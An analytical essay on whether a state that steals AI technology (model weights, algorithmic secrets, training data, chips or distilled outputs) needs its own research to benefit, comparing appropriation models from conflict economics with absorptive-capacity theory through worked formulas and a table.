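# Absorptive Capacity and AI Theft: Does Stealing AI Technology Replace Domestic Research or Require It?

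## The question, and what there is to steal

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive capacity*, defined this concept from the economics of innovation as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. States can also have or lack this ability, so how much it matters when a foreign state steals AI technology depends partly on what that state can do with it. Such theft now concerns both governments and AI companies. When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts which problems in AI security mattered most, a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first.

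Suppose two states steal copies of the same AI model from the same company. They have equal budgets and equally large data centres, but one has thousands of researchers who have built models before, while the other has technicians who can run a data centre and almost nobody who has built a large model. Does the state without researchers gain as much from its copy as the state with them? And does the government that has the researchers cut their budget, because the theft has delivered what they were working towards, or hire more of them to make use of the stolen model?

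One answer is that theft replaces research. This reasoning comes from appropriation models in economics, in which an actor divides its resources between producing goods and seizing or defending them. A bandit who steals a sack of grain eats as well as the farmer who grew it, and he can't plough while he is raiding. If an AI model is like the grain, the state without researchers gains at least as much from stealing it as the state with researchers, which can now manage with fewer. Helen Toner, who leads a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, made a similar point in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She said that a thief who obtains a trained model gets its capabilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into making it.

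The theory of absorptive capacity gives the opposite answer, that a thief needs research before the theft is worth much. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that firms do research both to invent things and to be able to learn from competitors and from university and government laboratories. They showed that leaks of knowledge between firms may encourage research, since a firm needs research of its own to profit from what others know. Economists had usually expected leaks to discourage research, because an inventor who cannot keep the returns has less reason to invent. Applied to the two burglar states, the argument implies that the one with researchers gains more from the theft and has good reason to keep them on. But the original argument was about firms in an industry, and extending it to a government with a stolen file requires further work, as does showing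 that an AI model resembles a sack of grain.

Economists would frame the disagreement as whether theft and own research, meaning the acquiring state's spending on its own research and development, are substitutes or complements. Two things are substitutes if having more of one lowers the value of having more of the other, and complements if it raises that value. A household that buys a washing machine has less use for the launderette and more use for washing powder, so the machine is a substitute for the launderette and a complement to the powder. Similarly, a successful theft makes the next million spent on own research worth less than before if the two are substitutes, and more if they are complements. The definition concerns the value of the next million, not the value of the whole budget. Most of a state's progress could come from its own researchers even if, after a theft, extra researchers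 would add little.

### How an AI model is made and run

The models at issue are general-purpose ones, like those behind chatbots and programming assistants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build them. Each model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are recorded as numbers called weights. Developers train the network on examples instead of setting the weights by hand. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. Training produces a large file of these weights. Even specialists have a poor understanding of how the weights produce the model's behaviour, so a developer can own a working model, and even have built it, without being able to explain why it works.

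Training happens in stages that need different resources. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they expose the network to billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Computing hardware and the time spent on it are called compute. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. Developers may train it further on selected examples, or reward it for good answers and penalise it for bad ones, as judged by people or automatic checks. This stage takes a moderate amount of compute and a lot of skilled labour, and since early 2025 it has supplied a growing share of the improvement in leading models. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

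Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, is a much smaller job than training one. Someone puts in a question, and the chips combine it with the stored weights to produce an answer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, cited a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, and estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. At that rate, the money spent on training GPT-4 would have paid for about 12 trillion words of output. These figures are old, and the gap is not always so wide for a single answer today, because newer "reasoning" systems use extra compute to work through intermediate steps before they reply. Still, a developer has to pay for training before the model gives its first useful answer, and someone who copies the weights avoids that expense.

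A developer's methods and the software around its model also matter to a thief. Besides getting data and chips, developers have to decide how to lay out the network, how to filter the data, what order to train in and what to do when a training run goes wrong. They keep much of this to themselves, and the unpublished part is called algorithmic secrets. Developers also add other software to the finished model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components, and AI agents depend on additional code that lets a model plan and use tools. A thief who copies only the weights gets none of that software.

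### Five things a thief can take

Toner divides an AI company's secrets into its models and their three inputs: algorithms, data and hardware. A model's outputs, which a customer can collect through an ordinary account, are a fifth target. For this report, the main difference between these targets is whether the thief gets a finished product or knowledge of how to make one.

Anyone who can switch on a finished product and supply what it runs on can use it, but know-how is useful only to people and organisations able to act on it. Some know-how is tacit, meaning that people hold it through practice and have never written it down. Andrew Lohn, a colleague of Toner's, gives the example of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints very fine circuits on chips. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), he told a US congressional commission that the machine is hard to build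 even with stolen designs, and that keeping it running when something breaks takes decades of experience held by teams of engineers. Someone who stole a working machine would have a product but might lack the know-how to repair it.

Model weights are the clearest example of a finished product. The file for one of today's leading models is probably several terabytes, which makes it awkward but not impossible to smuggle out of a company's network. It contains the result of all the compute, data and method that went into training. RAND listed only two other things a thief would need to use a stolen model without restriction: compute for inference and the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network before training begins. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the file.

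Methods are know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), covers techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems, but excludes weights and raw datasets. These insights range from ideas that can be explained in a sentence or two of conversation to complete training pipelines with tens of thousands of lines of code. They are spread across code, documents, messages between colleagues and people's heads, so a company cannot lock them in one place as it can a file of weights. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, an almost threefold saving each year. This most obviously benefits those who train models, but the study also includes techniques for running finished models more cheaply or getting better answers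 out of them, which could interest a state that does no training.

Training data is harder to classify. For a leading model, it includes collections of text containing trillions of words, examples that people have written for important uses, and rankings of alternative answers. A dataset may be finished, but a thief still has to train a model on it, so for a thief's purposes it belongs with know-how. A carefully filtered collection also reflects its makers' judgement about what a model should learn from.

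Chip designs are also know-how, but for making a different product, the chip. Toner rates them as the most sensitive secrets in AI hardware but adds that they are of limited use to a thief without access to the most advanced chip factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. The chips themselves are finished products, and Chinese companies have smuggled billions of dollars' worth of them, according to Lohn.

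To steal a model's outputs, the thief sends it large numbers of questions and trains another model on the replies. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it on their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Each reply is a finished piece of text or code, but the distiller wants it as training material, so outputs taken this way are an ingredient like any other data. Toner says distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building its own model, but is firm that it cannot take a model wholesale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation also cannot directly push the most advanced capabilities further, because it needs a more capable model to copy from.

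Sources disagree about how much work distillation saves. A 2026 joint advisory from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, calls distillation the core of those companies' development strategy and credits it with significantly shorter development times and lower training costs. Toner, who testified five months earlier and relied on public information, thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep so close behind American ones. These positions are closer than they seem, because a company could save months through distillation and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers.

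The line between product and know-how is not perfectly sharp. Besides using stolen weights to answer questions, a thief can modify the model and build on it, which is itself a kind of research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that access to weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so a thief with able researchers may get know-how from a finished product. Know-how is also becoming easier to copy. Companies that reorganise their work around AI agents are putting much of what their engineers used to keep in their heads into machine-readable form, and Lohn warns that this increases the share of an organisation's expertise that a cyber intruder can take.

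## Appropriation models: theft as an alternative to production

In 1906 the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto wrote that people direct their efforts either to producing goods or to appropriating goods that others have produced (quoted in Skaperdas and Vaidya, *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, 2026). For most of the following century, economists nevertheless built models in which property was secure and cost nothing to protect, so nobody in them had a reason to steal. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, who thought the choice between production and appropriation mattered for understanding economic development, was probably the first to model it, in 1954. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), who trace this history in *Economics of Conflict*, could find no discernible effect of his model on other economists.

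Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, revived the subject in the late 1980s. In his account, a rational person, group or nation can earn income by producing or by seizing, and divides its effort so that a little more of either would yield the same return. A farmer who gains more from an hour of raiding than from an hour of ploughing will raid for longer. But he raids the easy targets first, and each extra hour away takes him from more valuable farm work, so he stops when another hour of raiding would bring in no more than an hour of ploughing.

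### The parts of the model

Caruso's *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict* sets out Hirshleifer's 1988 model as four equations. Each of two parties divides a fixed stock of resources between production, which economists in this field call butter, and fighting, which they call guns. The resource constraint is that butter plus guns equals resources, so more guns means less butter. Both parties' butter goes into a single pool. A contest success function converts the resources they put into guns into each party's chance of winning the pool or, if they settle without a fight, its share. A party's income is that share multiplied by the size of the pool.

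In the simplest version, a party's share of the pool equals its share of all the guns. Buying one more gun therefore gives it a larger share of a smaller pool. When both parties choose their best reply to each other, each spends a quarter of their combined resources on guns, so half of the total goes into the contest. If one starts with 100 units and the other with 60, each buys 40 units of guns, they produce 60 and 20 units of butter, and they split the 80 equally. The richer party ends up 60 units worse off than if nobody had armed, and the poorer one only 20.

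Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer party has less to lose by neglecting production, so it puts a larger share of its resources into guns and catches up. The two incomes are equal as long as the richer party starts with at most three times the poorer party's resources. Above that ratio, the poorer party spends everything on guns and still narrows the gap.

Fighting is not inevitable in models of this kind. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, found that both parties may arm, only one may, or neither may. Neither arms when guns do little to change the outcome and the parties are about equally useful in production. Other things being equal, he found, the party whose resources are more productive has less power. *Anarchy* (2005), his later and simpler presentation, explains that a country that is good at making butter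 gives up more butter for each gun, so it makes fewer guns. His example is the nomads of Central Asia, who produced little and repeatedly conquered settled empires that produced a great deal, though he warns against taking the result literally.

In both models, the same guns are used for attack and defence. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, separated offensive weapons from fortifications, so their model explains how secure property is by how much each side spends on each. They were especially interested in when nobody would buy offensive weapons. Their distinction suits technology theft, where the thief pays for hackers and agents while the owner pays for locks and guards.

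The contest success function needs a closer look, because the formula for theft depends on it. If G₁ and G₂ are the two sides' spending on guns, the ratio form gives side 1 a winning chance of

G₁ᵐ / (G₁ᵐ + G₂ᵐ)

The exponent m measures how strongly a lead in spending turns into a lead in results. A side that outspends its opponent two to one wins 59% of the time if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1 and 89% if m is 3. Hirshleifer (1989) showed in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that when m is 1 or less, each further unit of spending adds less to the chance of winning than the one before, but when m is above 1, each unit at first adds more. A higher exponent can also be interpreted as a smaller role for luck in deciding who wins.

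For theft, the natural version is the ratio form with m equal to 1, s/(s+d), where s is theft effort (what the acquiring state spends on stealing) and d is security (how hard the rival's technology is to steal). *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a review of contest models, recommends this form for problems of cybersecurity investment because more effort always helps, but by less and less. Hirshleifer disliked its odd implication that a side that spends nothing loses everything to an opponent that spends anything at all. This may be roughly right for an unguarded secret. A larger worry is that Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of any such function, so an exponent of 1 is a convenient assumption.

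### From stolen butter to stolen technology

These models were about food, land and other output. Technology does appear in Skaperdas's version, but as a number that determines how much butter a country gets from its resources. Raiders can carry off the butter, but not the method of making it. To apply the model to AI, someone has to decide where stolen technology belongs in it, and the simplest choice is to treat it like butter:

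capability = r + p(s)X, where p(s) = s/(s+d) and r + s is fixed

Here r is the state's own research, and X is the rival's knowledge, the stock of technology the state could steal. X has to be in the same units as r, so it's easiest to think of X as the amount of research the stolen technology would save. The state gets X with probability p(s), and the formula gives its average capability.

The state now has the farmer's problem. If it moves one unit of money from research to theft, it loses one unit of capability and gains dX/(s+d)², the increase in its chance of success multiplied by the prize. It should keep moving money until that gain falls to 1, at s = √(dX) − d. If X is smaller than d, even the first unit spent on theft brings in less than research would, so the state shouldn't steal at all. If X is larger than d, the state should spend more on theft as the prize grows, and take all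 of that money from research.

A state facing almost no security needs to spend almost nothing on theft, so its research budget hardly shrinks. While the rival's technology is still easy to steal, better security leads the state to put more effort into theft. That effort peaks where d is a quarter of X. Beyond that point, the state responds to better security by shifting money back to research.

Theft and research therefore compete only because they share a budget. The formula adds r to p(s)X, so another unit of research adds one unit of capability whether or not the theft has succeeded. If the state paid for its spies from a separate fund, a successful theft would give it no reason to change its research spending. The additive model can explain why a government would fund spies instead of laboratories, but not why a government that already has the stolen AI model would dismiss its researchers,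 which was the other half of the story about the bandit and the grain. The additive model could explain that only if theft made further research less valuable.

Some writing on AI strategy treats theft in much the same way, without the algebra. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), on a possible American project to build artificial superintelligence, argues that adversaries might keep pace by stealing the project's research and outputs, and that theft of model weights would particularly threaten an American lead. This amounts to adding X to r. Whether it is accurate depends on four assumptions of the additive form: that stolen technology is usable immediately, that the thief needs no skill to use it, that the victim loses what the thief takes, and that one budget pays for both theft and research.

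### Is the loot usable at once?

Treasure is the easy case because a thief can spend a gold coin without doing anything to it first. Caruso retells the historian David Landes's story of the *Madre de Deus*, a Portuguese ship carrying jewels, pearls, coins and fine cloth that an English squadron captured off the Azores in 1592. The sailors filled their pockets before their commander could take charge, and traders and thieves came from as far as London to buy or steal the loot. The cargo, worth an estimated half a million pounds, shrank to £140,000.

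Even physical loot often needs something else to be useful. Skaperdas points out that an army may win land whose inhabitants have fled, leaving it with too few workers for the land it holds. Hirshleifer notes that even a victor who meets no resistance needs resources to find and extract the spoils. Stolen technology is usually more like the empty land than like coins, since a training method is useful only once someone trains a model with it, and weights need chips to run on. Weights come closer to satisfying the premise, because RAND's list of further requirements was so short. A state that already has a suitable data centre may be able to use them nearly as easily as stolen coins.

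### Does the thief need skill?

Herschel Grossman, who worked with Kim on fortifications, later applied the same approach to ideas. In *Inventors and Pirates* (2000), creative people choose whether to invent or to pirate the inventions of others, and inventors divide their time between creating and guarding. Grossman assumed that geniuses and ordinary people are equally good pirates. As a result, if geniuses are rare enough and talented enough, they all become inventors and the less talented all become pirates.

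This is plausible for music, one of his examples, because copying a song takes no musical talent, but it's less plausible for engineering. Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus (2022), in *Eavesdropping and Innovation*, recall that Francis Cabot Lowell spent time with Britain's spinning and weaving machines in the 1800s, memorised their design, and built his own after returning to the United States. A visitor who understood nothing about machinery could have spent a month with the same looms and learned very little.

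*Inventing or spying?* (Cozzi 2001) models thieves more like Lowell. Its spies are research workers who could be inventing, but spend some of their time looking for hints in each other's unfinished work. In this model, a larger skilled population has a stronger incentive to spy relative to inventing, so the skilled do the stealing as well as the research. Grossman allowed in a footnote that geniuses might also be better pirates, and his result can still hold if talent helps them more in creating ideas than in pirating them. But in that case, a shortage of talent also hurts the thief.

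Just Security, an online publication on law and national security, discussed distillation campaigns that came to light in February 2026 and concluded that the copying laboratory's gain probably depends on how well it can integrate the data into its own training. Two laboratories could therefore collect identical answers from the same model and gain different amounts of capability. The additive formula can't account for that difference because it assigns both laboratories the same X.

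### Does the owner lose what the thief takes?

Of these models' premises, the one that fails most plainly for information is that theft deprives the owner of what is taken. A spy who copies a file leaves the original in place, unlike nomads who drive off a herd. The formula for the thief's capability still holds, because what the rival has left doesn't affect it. But in Hirshleifer's model, seizing creates nothing and wastes the resources spent on guns, whereas copying can leave the two sides with more technology in total than they had before. *An Inquiry Into the Rationale for Economic Espionage* (Whitney and Gaisford, 1999) found that two producing countries that spy on each other may both end up better off, because the spying spreads technology between them.

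The premise is false of the technology itself, but it can be true of the profit or advantage that the owner hoped to get from it. Grossman applied it to revenue. He assumed that piracy leaves total sales revenue unchanged, so the inventor loses whatever the pirates earn, even though the inventor still has the idea. Similarly, if the United States wants to be ahead of China in AI, a copy of the best American model in Beijing reduces that lead without removing anything from American servers.

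Because technology can be copied, the formula's adding of stolen technology to the thief's own is also a problem. A second sack of grain feeds as many people as the first, but a second copy of the same blueprint is worth almost nothing. If the thief's researchers have already worked out half of what the rival knows, stealing all of X adds only the other half, and the formula counts the shared half twice. Where research and theft would supply the same knowledge, success in one lowers the value of the other. This rivalry is stronger than competition for money, and treating technology as an ordinary good like butter leaves it out.

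### Does one budget pay for both?

Cozzi's research workers satisfy this premise exactly, because searching for someone else's hints takes time away from inventing. States fit it less well. Skaperdas treats each country as a single actor and deliberately leaves out the bargaining among groups inside it. In practice, an intelligence service pays for spies and hackers, while ministries, universities and companies pay for research. A finance ministry can shift money between them over several years, but it can't shift people the same way, since an officer who is good at recruiting informants may not know how to train a neural network.

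The premise is weaker still for AI, because private companies pay for much of the research. When a government steals technology and gives it to a company, taxpayers fund the theft and the company's research budget is untouched. The company decides how to use its researchers on other grounds. The premise fits better when a company steals the technology itself, as with distillation, because its engineers have to choose between designing a new training method and collecting answers from a rival's model.

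### What the simple model is good for

The appropriation models describe stolen technology badly, but it would be unfair to reject them for that. Hirshleifer and his successors wanted to know why rational actors spend resources on taking things, which actors spend the most, and how much everyone loses as a result. A model can answer these questions without specifying what is taken. *The Costs of Conflict* quotes Hirshleifer's remark that in his 1988 model "there is coercive taking but no actual battle". This makes the model a better starting point for studying espionage than most models of war.

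Grossman's paper shows how useful it can be to treat every stolen idea as a quantity of revenue. Surprisingly, when geniuses are rare in his model, inventors spend more time guarding their ideas than would maximise the total value of the ideas created. Guarding takes time they could have spent inventing, and part of what they gain from it is money that would otherwise have gone to pirates.

Some stolen goods also work immediately, or almost immediately. A smuggled chip does the same calculations as one bought legally. A RAND brief on model weights, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), warns that stealing them lets attackers exploit the model for their own use. The additive form may be close enough for a state that only wants to run the model, but it is less suitable for one that wants to build on what it has stolen. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* describes a hypothetical theft of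 an unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast. Such a model would multiply the thief's own research, so it would be worth most to a state that already did a lot of research.

To account for land whose people had fled, Skaperdas suggests a version of the model in which the benefit of a captured good depends on how much the winner has of another good that cannot be seized. If that other good is the ability to do research, a thief with very little of it gains little even from stealing a lot. But in his version each side starts with a given amount of the other good, whereas a state has to build its research ability, largely by doing research.

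## Absorptive capacity: research as the means of using others' knowledge

Firms that do their own research are better at using other people's. Cohen and Levinthal explain this pattern partly through findings on how prior knowledge helps individuals learn. In one experiment they describe, students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom LISP was their first programming language, partly because the Pascal students understood the concepts behind the commands.

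Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it. Suppose a chemical company comes across a competitor's recipe for a stronger plastic. Its staff have to notice that the recipe is better than their own, understand why it calls for an unusual temperature, and get it working in a factory with different equipment. Unless they can do all three, the recipe is worthless to the company. People who have spent years developing plastics probably can, so a company that does research gets much of its absorptive capacity as a by-product.

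One brilliant employee isn't enough for a firm to use outside knowledge. Many firms rely on what Cohen and Levinthal call gatekeepers, who follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues, but the colleagues need enough background to understand the explanations. Hiring helps less than one might expect, because new recruits may know the science but don't know the firm's equipment, routines and problems. Much of that knowledge is tacit, so they can only learn it on the job.

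Because learning builds on earlier learning, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back into it. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout. The firm no longer has people who would notice an important advance, so it sees no reason to start investing again. If it does notice one, it has to pay more to reach a given level of expertise than if it had started earlier. Cohen and Levinthal cite Robert Reich, who worried that the American company Monsanto's decision to stop making one type of silicon might be irreversible.

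### Why leaks can encourage research

Economists call knowledge that leaks from one firm to another a spillover. In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a firm can use only part of what leaks. If r is the firm's own research and X is its competitors', the firm's stock of knowledge is

knowledge = r + β × a × X

where β is the share of competitors' research that leaks out and a is the fraction of the leak that the firm can use. This fraction is the firm's absorptive capacity. It rises with r and falls with δ, the difficulty of absorption. Suppose competitors do 100 units of research, half of it leaks, and the firm can use a fifth of the leak. It gains 10 units. If it does enough extra research to use three tenths of the leak, it gains 15, on top of whatever the extra research discovers. Knowledge from universities and government laboratories enters the model in the same way.

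Research increases a firm's absorptive capacity, its ability to use others' knowledge, so a firm gains more from its own research when its competitors leak more. Leaks of its own discoveries discourage a firm from doing research, but Cohen and Levinthal showed in 1989 that the first effect can be stronger. When it is, leaks raise research spending across the industry.

This is most likely where learning is hard. In such an industry, research does more to increase how much a firm can absorb, and leaks of the firm's own knowledge are less of a threat because competitors struggle to use them. It is also more likely where one firm's progress does little to reduce another's profits, as in a market with many competitors.

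Cohen and Levinthal expected a firm to need more research of its own to absorb outside knowledge when that knowledge is complex, is unwritten, builds on many earlier findings, comes from a fast-moving field, or was produced by people with other problems in mind. By the last standard, a university physics paper is harder to absorb than advice from an equipment supplier. If anyone could use the knowledge without special expertise, a firm's own research would not affect how much it absorbed.

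### The evidence from American manufacturers

Nobody can observe absorptive capacity directly, so Cohen and Levinthal tested whether firms spent more on research where the theory gave them more reason to learn. They took research spending and sales for 1975 to 1977 from the US Federal Trade Commission, which had figures for 1,719 business units of 318 firms. Richard Levin and colleagues had separately surveyed managers of research laboratories, who rated how relevant eleven fields of science were to progress in their industry, how much outside sources such as universities and suppliers contributed, and how well firms could protect their inventions. Cohen and Levinthal treated weak protection as a sign of heavy knowledge leakage. They then used regressions to estimate how research spending as a percentage of sales varied with each rating, holding the other ratings and the state of demand constant.

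The survey did not measure how hard learning was, so they judged this by how closely each source of knowledge served industry's needs. Basic sciences such as physics should be harder to absorb than applied ones such as metallurgy, and should therefore require more research. The results fit this prediction. In one version of the estimates, a one-point increase in a basic science's rating on a seven-point scale was associated with research spending higher by 0.19% of sales, while the same increase for an applied science was associated with spending lower by 0.08% of sales. Computer science, which they had classed as applied, looked more like a basic science, perhaps because it was advancing so fast. As predicted, among outside sources, knowledge from universities was associated with the most research, followed by knowledge from government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers,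 although not every difference was statistically significant.

There is less evidence that leaks can raise research spending. Leaks discouraged research less in industries that relied on basic science, as the theory predicts. Cohen and Levinthal also had enough data to examine food processing, chemicals, machinery and electrical equipment separately, and found that research spending rose with leakage in chemicals and electrical equipment. When they included business units that did no research, the result was in the same direction but narrowly missed statistical significance, and they acknowledged that it was not a direct test of their model. So the evidence for the theory's most surprising prediction comes from two American industries in the 1970s and relies on managers' opinions about how well firms could protect inventions.

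The economist Jaffe found a related pattern in patents. Firms got more patents per dollar of their own research when other firms working on similar technologies did a lot of research, and the firms that did the most research themselves gained the most. The other firms' research lowered the profits and market value of firms whose own research was well below average.

These results show that a firm's own research and outside research are worth more together, but not why. *Spillovers Reconsidered* (v. Graevenitz, 2004) pointed out that learning is only one possible reason. Suppose one company has developed a better battery and another a better motor. Each invention may make the other more valuable even if both are easy to understand. This matters for theft because a state that only lacks a battery to go with a stolen motor could buy or steal one, but a state that can't understand the motor needs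 engineers. The same objection applies to later studies, including one of industries in rich countries, which found that those doing more of their own research were better at absorbing knowledge from the technological frontier.

### How much outside knowledge is usable?

Cohen and Levinthal's formula has an odd feature. The fraction a firm can use depends on its own research but not on how much its competitors know, so a small laboratory absorbs the same fraction of a vast stock of outside knowledge as of a modest one. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, replaced it with a more general form:

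y = y(r, X, δ)

Here y is the amount of outside knowledge that the firm can use, which can never exceed X, the total amount that exists. The difficulty δ runs from 0, where the firm can use everything, to 1, where it can use nothing. Between these extremes, more research of either kind raises y, but an extra unit of X always adds less than one unit to y.

Leahy and Neary's parameter δ covers several sorts of difficulty, including the complexity of the technology, the firm's skill at reverse engineering, and how far the firm's research has diverged from its competitors'. The same blueprint can therefore have a low δ for one country and a high δ for another.

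Leahy and Neary prove that a firm's own research becomes more valuable when absorption takes effort, because an extra unit lets the firm use more of what others know in addition to producing its usual discoveries. They also prove that the effective spillover, which is the value of an extra unit of other firms' research relative to an extra unit of the firm's own, becomes smaller, both because the firm can use only part of what others discover and because its own research is now more valuable.

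A specific formula makes both results easier to see. Kamien and Zang (2000), in *Meet me halfway*, modelled firms that choose how specialised to make their research, and Leahy and Neary use a simpler version from an unpublished draft of that paper:

y = (1−δ) × r^δ × X^(1−δ)

Suppose the rival's knowledge, X, is 10. If δ is 0.5, raising own research from 1 to 4 doubles usable outside knowledge, from 1.58 to 3.16. If δ is 0.1, the same increase raises it only from 7.15 to 8.21. When technology is easy to absorb, a state that does little research can already use most of the rival's knowledge, so more research can't add much.

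The table gives these and other values. The last two columns show how much total knowledge, r + y, rises per unit of a small increase in r or X, starting from r = 4 and X = 10. In this total, a unit of usable outside knowledge is assumed to be worth as much as a unit of the state's own.

| Difficulty δ | Usable knowledge y at r = 1 | Usable knowledge y at r = 4 | Gain per extra unit of own research | Gain per extra unit of rival's knowledge |
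|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 7.15 | 8.21 | 1.21 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 3.16 | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 1.10 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

At a difficulty of 0.5, an extra unit of one's own research is worth 1.40 units, of which 0.40 comes from better absorption. An extra unit of the rival's knowledge is worth 0.16. The effective spillover is 0.16 divided by 1.40, or about 0.11. It would be 1 if absorption were effortless.

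The fourth column rises and then falls, and Leahy and Neary show that this follows from their general assumptions. Research can't improve absorption that is already effortless or that is impossible, so it helps most somewhere in between. A technology that is harder to use therefore doesn't always justify more spending on research to absorb it. If the technology is difficult enough, a thief would do better to pursue research for its own sake and give up on stealing.

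When δ is above 0, a state that does no research (r = 0) gets nothing from stealing (y = 0), however much its rival knows. When δ is 0, y equals X whatever the state spends on research. The appropriation model adds all of X to r after a successful theft, so it is the limiting case of the absorption model in which stolen technology needs no absorbing.

The formula makes the difference between no research and a little research look very large. At a difficulty of 0.1, a state with r of just 0.01 can already use 4.5 of the rival's 10 units. So even if a thief needs research, the amount may be trivial. The formula also breaks down when a state does far more research than its rival. At the same difficulty, once r passes about 29, y exceeds X, meaning the state absorbs more than its rival knows. Leahy and Neary note this flaw, but it matters little for a thief that is behind.

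### Is any research strictly necessary?

Leo Grünfeld, a Norwegian economist, thought that firms could absorb some knowledge without doing research, since schools and universities teach a good deal of it to everyone. In Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, the fraction of outside research that a firm can use is

(g + kr) / (1 + kr)

where g is the fraction it gets for free and k measures how much research helps it learn. If g is 0.3 and k is 1, a firm that does no research can use 30% of what its competitor discovers. With one unit of research it can use 65%, and with four units 86%.

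Bae (2016), in *R&D Spillovers with Endogenous Absorptive Capacity*, objected that free absorption contradicts the idea of absorptive capacity. This is fair as a point about the definition, but a country with no research programme in a field may still have engineers who have read the textbooks, and they would probably learn something from a stolen design. Grünfeld's version is more realistic about such a country, provided that r means current research spending and not everything its people have learned.

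Grünfeld also questioned whether the need to absorb makes firms do more research. In his model, two identical firms choose their research budgets and then compete to sell the same product. With k at 1 and nothing absorbed for free, each firm in a small market does 1.30 units of research, compared with 0.80 if nothing leaked. In a market ten times the size, each does 6.84 units, compared with 8 if nothing leaked. Firms in the larger market do so much research that they can already absorb most of what their competitor discovers, so further research hardly improves their own learning, but it does help the competitor, which is equally good at absorbing.

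Even in the larger market, firms do more research because they need it to absorb others' knowledge. If the same fraction of knowledge leaked but firms could use it without doing their own research, Grünfeld's equations imply that each firm would do only about 4.7 units. Research still falls overall because firms fear helping a competitor. A state that steals from a rival that doesn't steal back has much less of this fear, so the incentive to do research could be stronger for a thief than for the firms in these models.

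Bae's own model divides research into two kinds. One produces new inventions. The other consists of projects similar to a competitor's and makes the firm better at absorbing the competitor's work. When more knowledge leaks, firms invent less and exploit their competitors' work more. The fall in inventing is larger, so total research falls. If governments behaved like Bae's firms, a country with productive spies might close some of its laboratories and hire more engineers to take foreign machines apart. Its total research spending would fall, even though it couldn't use the stolen technology without research.

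### What else builds the capacity?

Economists often measure absorptive capacity by research spending because the figures are available, but Cohen and Levinthal did not claim that research was its only source. Firms also build it by manufacturing, which teaches them to recognise better production methods, and by sending staff for advanced technical training. A country with large factories and good engineering schools might therefore absorb stolen production methods easily even if it reports little research. Another might absorb almost nothing despite heavy research spending, because the research is in unrelated fields.

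The formulas also use only one year's research, but much of the capacity comes from what people learned in earlier years. A country that halves its research budget doesn't immediately lose half its ability to understand foreign technology, because most of the experienced researchers are still there. The loss comes later, as some of them move to other work and fewer people are trained to replace them.

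Research spending may also affect learning differently over time. *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning* used patent citations to trace what alliance partners learned from each other. Firms that spent heavily on research learned less at the start of an alliance but considerably more later. If thieves follow the same pattern, the benefit of research would be easy to miss in the first year or two after a theft.

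### From firms that learn to states that steal

Economists have extended the theory from firms to countries. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, discuss models in which the further a country is behind the frontier (the most advanced technology in existence), the more it has to copy and the larger the skilled workforce it needs to do so. A country with too few skilled workers falls further behind. Aghion and Jaravel add that where absorptive capacity is very low, extra outside knowledge may give private firms no more reason to build it. This counts against the idea that theft always encourages research, because a country that can't understand the technology it has already stolen has little reason to hire engineers when it steals more.

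Most of the evidence concerns firms that learn openly, often from people willing to help. Bae cites Edwin Mansfield's 1985 finding that details of a new product or process usually reached competitors within a year, through suppliers, customers, patents, conferences, reverse engineering and employees who changed jobs. Mowery, Oxley and Silverman (1996), in *Strategic Alliances and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer*, found that alliance partners passed on more knowledge when they had an ownership stake in the arrangement, but that absorptive capacity explained the amount passed on in only some alliances. The source's cooperation therefore matters as well as the learner's skill. A thief usually can't ask the author of a stolen document to explain a confusing step, so the same technology is probably harder for a thief to absorb than for a licensed partner. A spy inside the rival's laboratory could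 make up some of the difference by explaining the technology.

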